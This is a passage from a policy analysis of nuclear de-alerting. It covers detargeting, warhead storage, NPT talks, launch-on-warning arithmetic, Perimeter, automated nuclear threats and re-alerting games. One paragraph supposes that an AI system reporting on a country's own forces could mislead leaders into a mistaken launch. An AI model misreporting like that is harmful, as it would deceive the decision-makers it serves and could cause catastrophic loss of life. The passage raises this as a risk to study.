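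Kristensen and McKinzie observe that none of the reductions in readiness since 1991 proved destabilising, although officials had warned that they would. This is good evidence that a stand-down need not be destabilising in itself. It is weaker evidence about a crisis, because both governments took the main steps while their relations were improving. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that countries are unlikely to try unilateral cuts unless relations are improving, so it may not matter much that such cuts are poorly verified. If that is right, the precedent is least useful to governments on bad terms, which have the most reason to worry about a false warning.

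In the early 1990s, American military staffs went on to study about 100 other ideas for de-alerting. They reportedly adopted some, though the details remain classified. Kristensen and McKinzie's list of later measures, which runs to 2010, includes no case of the United States or Russia taking a land-based missile off alert while planning to keep it. The measures that affected the land-based missiles they planned to keep reduced the number of warheads on each one but left the missile ready to fire.

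The number of alert warheads fell anyway, because the arsenals shrank. In 1998 Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, said the United States had a little over 2,300 nuclear weapons on alert, out of about 6,300 strategic warheads. He expected fewer than 1,000 under START II and fewer than 700 under a planned third treaty. At each stage about a third of the force would have remained on alert. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie put the American figure at about 920 and the world total at about 1,940. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the world total for January 2026 was 2,100 to 2,200. The two counts may not use exactly the same criteria, but they show no sign that the decline has continued.

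Barack Obama came closest to reopening the question of de-alerting. As a candidate in 2008 he pledged to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", and the pledge appeared on the White House website in early 2009 but disappeared within months. His administration's 2010 nuclear review kept the existing alert levels on the grounds that an enemy might be tempted to attack before re-alerting was complete.

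### Missiles aimed at the ocean

According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the same 2010 review supported continuing a milder measure, "open-ocean targeting". The practice goes back to a proposal Yeltsin made in 1993 and the agreement he reached with President Clinton in Moscow in January 1994.

A ballistic missile's guidance computer steers it toward coordinates stored in advance. Under the agreement, the day-to-day target for American missiles became a point in the open ocean instead of a place in Russia. The missiles stayed fuelled, armed and connected to their launch crews.

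Neither government promised to erase the wartime targets. Published estimates of the time needed to restore them range from seconds to minutes, perhaps because some are for one missile and others for the whole force. Either speed requires the coordinates to be readily available. Russian missiles revert to a wartime target if launched without another, so the coordinates evidently stayed in the computer. Blair and colleagues note that this target might be a Minuteman silo in Montana or a command centre in London.

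Blair and colleagues called the agreement "a welcome gesture" with little military significance. The one practical benefit Strategic Command saw was that detargeting would reduce the consequences of an accidental launch. An American missile launched by a technical fault would probably come down in the sea. Detargeting Russian missiles gave Americans no such protection. Detargeting also would not stop a launch ordered by mistake, because carrying out a president's order includes giving the missiles their wartime targets.

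Detargeting was easy enough that other nuclear states adopted it too. Britain reached a similar agreement with Russia a month later, and China did so with Russia in 1994 and with the United States in 1998. France announced in 1997 that it no longer aimed its weapons at Russia. In 2000 all five countries jointly declared that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state. Their 2010 joint statement left this out. Kristensen and McKinzie found the omission disturbing, though it mattered mainly as a political signal.

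### British submarines at days' notice

Britain made a more substantial change in 1998. The Labour government announced in its Strategic Defence Review that only one missile submarine would be on patrol at any time, carrying 48 warheads, where previously there had been up to two with 48 warheads each. The submarine's "notice to fire" would routinely be days, rather than the few minutes of the Cold War.

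The British government considered going further by keeping the submarines in port and storing their warheads ashore, but decided that neither step would leave Britain with a credible minimum deterrent. Because Britain depends on a single submarine at sea, it has less room to experiment with such measures than a country with several at sea.

It is unclear how much of the notice period is a physical delay. As with NATO's aircraft, the crew might be able to get ready in much less than the official time, and Kristensen and McKinzie seem to have thought so. In 2012 they still counted the 48 British warheads among those that could be launched "within minutes or hours", although they believed British missiles needed longer preparation than American or Russian ones. Kristensen and Korda's 2026 count also includes British warheads among those at high operational alert.

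Even a purely procedural notice period has some value. A crew that does not expect to fire within minutes has less reason to rehearse doing so, and a prime minister who receives an alarming report does not face a routine designed for an immediate answer. But the prime minister could shorten the notice period at any time.

### Warheads kept apart from missiles

In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie counted 240 Chinese warheads, 100 Pakistani and 90 Indian, and listed none as on alert. All three countries kept their warheads separate from the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them. Kristensen and McKinzie believed that China's warheads were not even in military custody.

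These three countries stored warheads separately as an ordinary peacetime practice, not to comply with an agreement. Their governments faced serious rivals and apparently believed that missiles without warheads could still deter them, contrary to what Russian experts argued in the EastWest Institute's 2009 project. However, their arsenals were much smaller than Russia's, and they did not plan to destroy hundreds of enemy missiles at short notice. Their example shows that a government can base deterrence on unassembled weapons if it only wants to be able to retaliate eventually. A government that also wants to fight a nuclear war by striking the other side's forces will find separate storage much harder to accept.

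Kristensen and Korda think China and India may now put a few warheads on alert at times, which suggests that the practice of storing warheads apart from missiles has started to erode. It will probably erode further, partly because both countries now have missile submarines, and a submarine on patrol cannot fetch its warheads from a depot on land. China is also preparing to launch on warning, despite its no-first-use pledge.

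In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie warned that large countries' alert forces could push a smaller rival to put its own weapons on alert. China's recent behaviour fits the warning but does not prove it, because growing wealth and better technology would also have allowed China to modernise its force.

### Diplomacy since 2000

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for lower alert levels for years, chiefly through UN General Assembly resolutions. Kristensen and McKinzie, whose study New Zealand and Switzerland funded, wrote in 2012 that the calls had been repeated and overwhelming. These resolutions are not binding, and Russia and the United States have kept their missiles on alert.

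The other forum is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that keeping weapons on alert to fight a nuclear war more effectively is inconsistent with the promise to pursue disarmament. The parties review the treaty roughly every five years, and the documents they agreed in 2000 and 2010 both mentioned reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons.

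The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The dispute that prevented agreement was about Iran, not alert levels. The United States wanted the document to refer to Iran's nuclear programme, and the final draft still contained a paragraph, in brackets to mark disagreement, stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the review process.

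Agreement on the document would have changed little for missiles on alert. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) describes it as modest. The document would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, including the old language on operational status, which had not led Russia or the United States to take their missiles off alert.

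The negotiators had also weakened the text over four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. The first draft referred to no-first-use, a successor to New START, maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, and the risks of combining nuclear weapons with emerging technologies, including interference with communications and command systems. The last draft had none of these references. It instead had fuller passages on crisis communications, contacts between militaries, and discussion of the risks and benefits of new technology. Viet never put that draft to a decision, and the next review conference is not due until 2031.

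## Surviving forces as the condition for waiting out a warning

Despite three decades of proposals to de-alert them, Russian and American silo missiles remain ready to fire, so a president who receives a warning can still launch at once. Waiting is clearly better if the warning is false. If it is true, what a leader would lose by waiting depends on what the attack would destroy. A leader can ride out an attack without losing anything essential if enough weapons would survive to retaliate, and if someone with the authority to use them would survive and be able to reach the crews.

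Falcone and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, since the warning may be true or false and the president may launch or hold back. The two to avoid are failing to launch when the attack is real and launching when it is not. If the premises hold, failing to launch before impact is no longer a disaster, because the president can still launch afterwards.

Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the harm from losing vulnerable missiles before they can be used, and W the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting has an expected harm of pL and launching has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, so launching makes sense only if p is greater than W/(W + L). If a mistaken war would be 100 times as bad as losing the missiles, the president would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the attack was real. If more of the force would survive, L is smaller and the president has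 to be even surer.

### What the United States would lose by waiting

The United States has 14 missile submarines. *Nuclear weapons dangers and policy options* (Fetter, Garwin and von Hippel, 2018) estimates that on average about eight are at sea, where an enemy has almost no chance of finding them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the average load at 90 warheads per submarine, so those at sea carry about 720. The 400 Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each.

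Suppose a surprise attack destroys every silo, every bomber base and every submarine in port, but no submarine at sea. No bombers would be available to retaliate, because crews would need a day or two to arm and disperse them.

| Warheads available to retaliate | After riding out the attack | After launching on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 720 | 720 |
| Silo missiles | 0 | 400 |
| Bombers and submarines in port | 0 | 0 |
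| Total | 720 | 1,120 |

A president who waited would still have about 64 per cent of the warheads available for a launch on warning. The submarine figure could be somewhat lower. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the whole fleet carries about 970 warheads, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 12 operational submarines. If the warheads were spread evenly, about 650 would be at sea. Some of those submarines may also need most of a day to reach full alert, which would delay retaliation but not prevent it.

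The figure of zero surviving silo missiles is probably too low. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike.

Counting warheads understates what the silo missiles add, because their warheads are more powerful than most of those on submarines. If the submarines carry each type of warhead in the same proportion as the stockpile, firing the silo missiles as well would roughly double the total yield. But the smaller of the two main submarine warheads has about five times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and 720 warheads is more than three times Britain's stockpile. That is enough to make an attack on the United States ruinous for the attacker, even without the 400 warheads on silo missiles.

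The extra warheads matter mainly for counterforce, or attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons, sensors or command system. Fetter and colleagues write that the American arsenal is so large because its weapons are aimed mostly at military targets, above all Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. They cite a 2001 study which estimated that the direct effects of a 1,289-warhead attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 8 to 15 million people. Russia had more targets then, but even a launch on warning would not provide that many warheads today.

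George Lee Butler traced the bias toward early launch to the amount of destruction the war plan demanded. Planners had found that they could not guarantee that damage if the president rode out an attack, although the United States could still have retaliated.

Counterforce is also less useful to a country that has already been attacked. Many Russian silos would be empty by then, and Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the Russian strike. Silo missiles cannot hit Russian submarines at sea. According to Fetter and colleagues, a new fuze has made submarine warheads up to three times as likely to destroy a silo, so submarines can carry out more of the strikes that once required land-based missiles. The 400 extra warheads therefore add little that would justify acting on an unconfirmed warning.

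### Silo missiles as targets

The best argument for silo missiles is that destroying them would use up a large part of an attacker's arsenal. This argument does not depend on firing them early. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) makes it on the grounds that destroying a hardened silo takes more than one high-yield warhead. At two warheads for each of the 450 silos, 50 of which are empty but kept usable, an attacker would need 900. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all of Russia's land-based missiles carry about 892. Without the silos, an attacker could destroy the bombers and the submarines in port by striking three bomber bases and two submarine bases. The Heritage Foundation fears that so few targets might tempt an enemy to try.

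The silos would absorb those warheads even if the missiles inside were off alert, so this argument is compatible with both de-alerting and riding out an attack. It is weaker as a case for having silo missiles at all, because an attacker who struck only the five bases would still face about 720 warheads at sea. The silos would also draw hundreds of nuclear explosions onto American soil, and in the 2001 study the largest plumes of fallout came from Russia's missile fields.

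Fetter and colleagues would phase out silo missiles, as would William Perry, a former defense secretary. They regard launch on warning as the main danger and point out that only Russia has enough warheads to threaten the silos. China's 620 warheads are too few to aim two at each silo, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect it to have around 1,500 by 2035, which could be enough. Silo missiles also provide a backup in case submarines become easier to find.

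### The Sentinel programme

The United States is replacing the Minuteman with another silo missile, the Sentinel. The Air Force plans to buy 659 and deploy 400. Fetter (2026), in *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, reports that the estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025. He opposed the programme from the start and still thinks that extending the Minuteman's life would have been much cheaper, although many of its silos would have needed work too.

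Most of the Sentinel ICBM program's problems are with its ground infrastructure. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos and cables, but decided in spring 2025 to replace all 450 silos with new ones. It began a new environmental review in October 2026. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 of the new silos, just over a quarter, could be on land the Air Force does not yet own.

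The Pentagon revoked the programme's approval for full development because of the overruns and plans to decide on a new approval in 2027. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the first test flight should take place before March 2028, and the first missiles may not enter service until 2033. The office that manages the Minuteman has concluded that it could operate until 2050, although senior officials had earlier insisted that it could not last much longer.

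Several choices within the programme affect how well the force could survive an attack. The Air Force is considering building silos from precast concrete sections, which Kristensen and colleagues expect to be cheaper but less resistant to blast. Under the 2023 construction plan, 24 launch centres would replace the current 45, leaving fewer command posts for an attacker to destroy. The Pentagon might also put more than one warhead on some missiles to make up for delays. Fetter and colleagues note that the United States reduced its missiles to one warhead each to make each silo a less attractive target, and adding warheads would reverse that effect.

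### Russia, China and Britain

Russia would lose far more by waiting. It typically has about four missile submarines at sea, according to Fetter and colleagues. If these carry an even share of the fleet's 704 warheads, they have between 250 and 350, depending on how many other submarines are loaded. Launching the land-based missiles on warning would add as many as 892 more warheads. Riding out an attack might leave Russia with only about a quarter of the warheads it could otherwise use, plus those on any truck-mounted missiles that were out of their garages and escaped. Many Russian silo missiles carry several warheads, so an attacker could destroy more than one warhead with each silo.

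Yet 300 warheads is about as many as France has in total. Russia could still retaliate on a scale that France considers sufficient, so it too would have enough surviving warheads, though with less to spare. Russian leaders are less confident. Kristensen and colleagues describe a long-standing belief in Moscow that American missile defences could one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Such defences have a better chance against a few hundred warheads than against a thousand. Fetter and colleagues think the side launching the missiles would still have a decisive advantage, because simple decoys can fool the defences.

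Because China has traditionally kept its warheads in storage, it has had no choice but to ride out an attack and rely on the attacker being unable to find them all. Nobody outside China can say how many of its 620 warheads would survive. The number may differ greatly between a surprise attack and one that follows weeks of tension, when crews would have had time to disperse the warheads.

China is developing two ways to preserve its ability to retaliate against a nuclear first strike. Submarines on near-continuous patrol, possibly with nuclear warheads aboard, would give it a larger second-strike force (weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards), making it safer to wait out a warning. An early-warning system lets it launch before incoming missiles land. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command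 centre within three to four minutes. Relying on the submarines would not expose China to false alarms in the same way as relying on early warning.

Britain loses very little by waiting, because it has no land-based missiles to protect and its submarine on patrol would be just as able to fire after an attack as before it. But the submarine force is under strain. Kristensen and Korda report that maintenance delays have lengthened British patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, which may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. Britain has also not successfully test-launched its missile in more than a decade. A country like North Korea, with about 60 warheads and no comparable submarine force, has much more reason to fear that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate.

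### Whether anyone could still give the order

Retaliation requires a living person with the authority to order it, some knowledge of what has happened, and a working link to the crews. All of these may be easier to destroy than a submarine hidden at sea. Launch on warning partly solves this because the president gives the order before an attack can kill him or cut him off.

To keep command going, the United States also has a legal line of presidential succession and aircraft that can serve as command posts and relay orders to submarines. Little public evidence shows how well these arrangements would work under attack. Peter Hayes argues in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give commanders false confidence. Falcone and colleagues add that an enemy might compromise the computers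 in these systems through the companies that supply the parts.

Submarines make an interruption in command less worrying because they can wait at sea for weeks. A country could still retaliate if a successor and a radio link emerged a day later. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to stop anyone from ever restoring command, and could not count on doing so. A country that wanted only to punish its attacker could tolerate the delay, but it would be much harder for one that planned to strike hundreds of military targets in a coordinated sequence.

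Kristensen and colleagues report that only three people in Russia are believed to have the briefcases used to authorise a launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. One of the other two must co-sign the president's order. An attack that killed all three could leave nobody with normal authority to retaliate. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to actions against vital state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Interference with the command system could therefore be grounds for a launch even if no missile had been fired.

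A deceiver could exploit this weakness without destroying anything, because riding out an attack requires surviving forces and a leader who trusts that they will survive. In the arithmetic above, a president launches if p is high enough, and false warning data would raise p. But a president who wrongly believed that an enemy had located the submarines, or that communications were about to fail, would overestimate L and might launch on a weaker warning. An AI system that reported on the condition of a country's own forces could therefore contribute to a mistaken launch without fabricating an incoming missile.

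Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led the North American Aerospace Defense Command. A president who receives a warning could order a delayed strike. The order would remain valid if the president died or lost contact, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. The president could also choose which forces to include, for instance keeping the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

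Delaying the launch order removes the fear of losing control, but missiles would launch unless the order was cancelled. Someone who faked an attack would only need to block the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake signals across several systems and then cut communications. They answer that the delay would leave time to find another channel, since in a false alarm no bombs would have damaged the network. That answer is good when the disruption is brief but weaker when the deception is sustained. The proposal would be much safer if crews could carry out the delayed order only after confirming nuclear explosions on American territory.

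### Pre-delegation and automatic retaliation

A leader can also protect retaliation by authorizing others in advance to launch (pre-delegation). Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. If officers can retaliate after the president's death, the president has less reason to hurry. But more people can then start a war, and they may be cut off and poorly informed when they have to decide. Someone could also trigger a launch without deceiving the president, by convincing such an officer that the leadership was dead.

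The Soviet Union automated part of this process with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

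Perimeter could have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, and its requirement for an actual explosion protected against a false report of incoming missiles. It also created new targets for manipulation. Faking three kinds of physical evidence at once would be hard, but breaking a communications link would be easier. An accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, could have met the system's conditions without a Soviet-American war. Replacing the separate sensors with a single AI judgement about whether an attack had occurred would remove much of the protection they gave.

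The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need a similar automated system based on AI, because faster and stealthier weapons might leave it no time to respond. The submarine figures weaken their case, because an attacker who struck without warning would still leave hundreds of warheads at sea. The remaining problem is getting an order to the submarines. More successors, command posts and communications links would help without allowing a machine to start the launch process.

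### A survey on automated nuclear threats

States might also automate launch to make their threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is usually irrational, so the target may assume that a human leader would back down. An automated system would launch anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. They then read versions in which Russia explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon. In these versions, either President Putin keeps control or an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether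 they would support defying it.

The first experiment surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. Participants rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely, when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. With the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, omitted a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

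The third experiment, a survey of 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, found the reverse. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. They saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, and backed down to avoid the worst case.

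The effects are modest and inconsistent, and they come from participants in one country responding to a hypothetical crisis. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove and could easily bluff about. The study is still a useful warning, because the imagined system is much more dangerous than Perimeter. The imagined system could launch without a nuclear explosion or a human decision, so one false sensor reading could trigger a launch.

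In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would reduce the temptation to automate out of fear of a first strike. Stronger forces would not discourage a government that wanted automation for blackmail. To address that case, they suggest a binding international ban, although they concede that it might be impossible to verify.

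## The argument that de-alerting makes crises more dangerous

Critics of de-alerting worry most about crises, when a government that had taken its missiles off alert might want to put them back on alert quickly. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, Bailey and Barish (1998) concluded that de-alerting would be extremely destabilising. They argued that de-alerted weapons are easier to destroy, that rivals would race to re-alert them, and that neither side could be sure the other was not cheating. They also thought the reform was hardly needed because existing safeguards prevented a hasty launch.

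### De-alerted weapons as targets

A missile that is ready to fire can leave its silo before an enemy warhead arrives. Bailey and Barish argue that if missiles were de-alerted, an attacker who had secretly kept some weapons on alert could strike with more confidence of escaping retaliation. A second strike might then destroy any weapons that survived the first but were not yet ready to use. Warhead storage is their clearest example. If the United States kept its warheads in a few depots, an enemy might need only a few weapons to cripple its ability to retaliate.

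Blair, who favours de-alerting, gives the same warning about depots. The argument is weaker for missiles in silos, because setting a safety switch does not make a silo any easier to destroy. Being on alert saves a silo missile only if the president launches on warning, which American officials say they do not depend on. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that US forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack", but also that de-alerting the silo missiles could give adversaries more incentive to attack. De-alerting seems unlikely to add much incentive when hundreds of warheads would survive at sea.

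Karas noticed the same tension in the 1990s. The United States then had 550 missiles in fixed silos, and Russia had at least three warheads for each of them on its SS-18s, which were well suited to destroying silos. By keeping its missiles in silos and declaring that it would not rely on launch on warning, the United States had implicitly accepted that it might lose them. Karas thought that giving up the option to launch on warning in exchange for de-alerting the SS-18s would not be a large sacrifice.

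The critics' better argument is that uncertainty deters. The Heritage Foundation points out that an adversary cannot be sure of destroying missiles that might already have left. The adversary only has to think a launch on warning is possible, even if unlikely. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues 2019), a study Congress ordered in 2018, advised against giving up prompt launch because the president would lose an option in extreme circumstances, and adversaries and allies would know it. But the study also acknowledged that a country riding out an attack on its silos loses much less when each missile carries one warhead. Keeping missiles ready to escape a real attack also makes it possible to fire them in response to a false alarm.

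### The re-alerting race as a game

Bailey and Barish expected each government to fear that its rival could re-alert faster. Both would therefore practise re-alerting in peacetime, perhaps compromising safety. Once both had started re-alerting in a crisis, neither would know whether the other meant to stop short of war. They also thought the United States might hesitate to re-alert because doing so would look provocative, leaving its weapons off alert while an enemy prepared to strike.

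A simple game shows when a race to re-alert would start. Two governments have de-alerted their weapons when a crisis begins. Each must decide whether to wait or re-alert without knowing what the other is doing. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one government, and the other's are the same.

| | The other side waits | The other side re-alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **Re-alert** | −1 | −10 |

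Re-alerting alone has a small downside because it raises tension. If both sides re-alert, they face each other mid-crisis with weapons ready. The worst outcome for either side is to wait while the other re-alerts, since a first strike could then destroy the waiting side's forces.

If each government is confident that the other will wait, neither has a reason to re-alert, but very little doubt is enough to change that. Let q be the probability that the other side is re-alerting. Waiting has an expected payoff of −100q. Re-alerting has an expected payoff of −1(1 − q) − 10q, or −1 − 9q. Re-alerting is therefore better when q is above 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent. A leader who was 98 per cent sure that the rival was waiting would still re-alert. The rival can work this out too, which gives it another reason to re-alert first.

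These numbers support Bailey and Barish, but the result depends heavily on the payoff of −100 for being caught waiting. If enough weapons would survive a first strike to raise that payoff to −12, re-alerting would be better only when q is above one third. If the payoff were above −10, a government would do better to wait even if it knew its rival was re-alerting. Blair made a similar argument to the US Senate in 1998. According to Karas, he said that Russian re-alerting would not strongly pressure the United States to follow, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate.

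The two governments may have different incentives to re-alert. Russia is more exposed because it keeps fewer submarines at sea, so it might re-alert at a 1 per cent suspicion while the United States would wait until 33 per cent. Russia would then start the race, and the United States would see real preparations. American submarines therefore cannot make a de-alerted world stable unless Russia is also confident that enough of its own weapons would survive.

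The game also assumes that neither government wants a confrontation. A government that expected to gain by re-alerting alone, because it planned an attack or wanted to intimidate its rival, would do so whatever it believed about the other side. The U.S. Department of Defense warned that de-alerting could encourage adversaries to raise their readiness "as a coercive measure". Forces that could survive an attack would reduce what an attacker could gain, but a government might still re-alert as a threat.

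China could become a third player. In testimony to Congress, Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, described a shift in Chinese policy toward launch on warning. If either of two rivals could inflict the −100 loss, and each decided independently, a suspicion of each of about 0.55 per cent would be enough to make re-alerting the better choice. American preparations aimed at China would also be visible to Russia, which might respond.

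### Blair's reply and the criteria for stability

Blair thinks the critics are wrong and that keeping missiles on alert makes crises more dangerous. In 2008 Russia and the United States kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready to launch, so a crisis could already set off "break-neck re-alerting" of the rest, as he put it. Chambers and colleagues, who want to keep prompt launch, agree that the United States could put its bombers back on alert and send more submarines to sea in a crisis, and they recommend planning and practising for it. This re-alerting would begin with hundreds of missiles already able to fire, so a leader who mistook the other side's preparations for an attack could launch at once. If no missiles were on alert at the start, the same mistake would at first lead only to more preparation.

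Blair also argued that governments could design de-alerted forces so that re-alerting first would gain a country little. Under his plan to store warheads in silos and launch tubes next to their missiles, the United States would also keep 143 bomber warheads at air bases. Each country would have a reserve of about 500 warheads, and an attacker who secretly re-alerted a handful of weapons could destroy only a small part of the other side's reserve.

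Storing warheads in central depots would require more safeguards. Blair wanted depots that could withstand a small nuclear attack and strict rules for any re-alerting. He also thought countries might need limits on conventional forces, because a government that was secretly re-arming could use those forces to stop its rival from re-arming too.

Two of the five criteria that Karas proposed for a stable system deal with the race to re-alert. One, survivability balance, concerns whether de-alerting would leave either side's forces more exposed to attack, given which of the enemy's weapons were also off alert. The other, timing equivalence, is that neither country should be able to re-alert early enough to strike before the other has finished re-alerting.

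Karas's analysis of warhead removal shows how hard equal timing would be to achieve. Some Russian missiles carried ten warheads, so if both countries re-armed the same number of missiles, Russia would regain more warheads. But the United States could reload its bombers much sooner than Russia could re-arm a large missile force, and the bombers could attack Russian missile bases before crews had finished re-arming the missiles. Karas also required that any plan to separate warheads from missiles not make the warheads easier to steal.

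Blair and Karas disagree mainly about how much a head start would matter. Blair thought a few hundred surviving warheads would deter any plausible attacker, in which case a rival's head start of a few days would be almost harmless. Karas quotes Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist who doubted that a small force could cover the targets needed to deter Russia, China and smaller adversaries. Payne's objection is about how large an arsenal should be. It does not show that a head start would let an attacker escape retaliation, and the race becomes dangerous only if one side believes it would.

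### Cheating and inspections

Bailey and Barish thought that inspectors could verify most forms of de-alerting only with low confidence, if at all. They also warned that in a crisis the host government might see foreign inspectors as "enemy agents" and restrict their access, a problem that better sensors would not solve. The other side would then lose information when it most needed it, and would probably take the restriction as a sign of re-alerting.

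In the game, poor verification increases q, because each government has more reason to suspect the other. How much this matters depends on what a country could gain by cheating. If Russia secretly left its silo missiles on alert, the United States would face the same Russian force that it faces now. American silo missiles could no longer launch on warning, but American submarines would still be hidden. But if both countries had moved all their warheads into a few depots, cheating with a handful of weapons could be decisive.

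### The dispute over "hair trigger"

The term "hair-trigger alert" suggests a gun that goes off at a light touch. George W. Bush used it as a candidate in 2000, when he called for taking as many weapons as possible off that status. His administration's 2002 nuclear review concluded that American forces were not on hair-trigger alert and that rigorous safeguards protected them, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Strategic Command prefers "day-to-day alert" and says that "hair-trigger alert" leaves out the deliberate steps needed to use a nuclear weapon.

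The U.S. Department of Defense repeated this position in 2022. It cited several layers of control over the missiles, and sensors that give "high confidence" that the United States would detect and correctly identify an attack. It added that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the phrase "day-to-day alert" disingenuous because one call from the president could launch hundreds of missiles.

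Ford (2010), a former American nonproliferation official, argues in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that both sides are partly right. He distinguishes between having the option to launch on warning and having a policy of doing so. He cites estimates that, late in the Cold War, the United States could have launched about 90 per cent of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of a valid order. In 2009 a Strategic Command spokesman confirmed that much of the missile force could still launch before incoming warheads landed. But neither the United States nor Russia had committed itself to launching on warning, and both had spent billions on forces meant to survive an attack.

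Bailey and Barish rely on coded orders, physical security and rules that require several people to act together. None of these would stop a launch the president ordered by mistake, because the order would be valid. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) warned that the pressure to diagnose and answer an attack quickly "could easily backfire catastrophically".

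Past false alarms do not settle the debate over de-alerting. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and officers alerted President Yeltsin that it might be an American missile. Within minutes the military determined that it was no threat. Bailey and Barish note that some observers took this as proof that the system worked, while others saw a dangerous near miss. Ford calls this problem "the catch 22 of close calls," a phrase from the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each caught error is evidence both that the checks work and that they are needed.

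The Defense Science Board raised a different objection in 1998. According to Brown and Lewis, it thought de-alerting American missiles would disturb a stable force without addressing the danger that worried people, a Russian mistake. Blair replied that Russia kept its missiles ready partly because it feared an American first strike, so American de-alerting would give it a reason to relax. That might work for steps Russia could see, but Karas doubted that Russia would de-alert any land-based missiles in return for an unverified promise about American submarines.

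Official policy has changed little. In *Proceedings*, Trachtenberg (2022), a former Pentagon official under President Trump, listed the rejection of de-alerting among the points on which the Biden administration agreed with its predecessors. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is still the last formal review, because the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the 2026 review, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force. If he succeeds, one of the main military reasons for launching quickly would weaken.

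### Ford's case for reducing the incentive to launch

*Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (Ford 2010) describes both camps as trying to give leaders more time, but at different points in a crisis. Supporters of de-alerting want more time after a warning arrives. Critics want leaders to be able to leave their forces alone in the days before a warning, when re-alerting might provoke the other side. If the missiles are already on alert, leaders can put off decisions about changing their forces' readiness.

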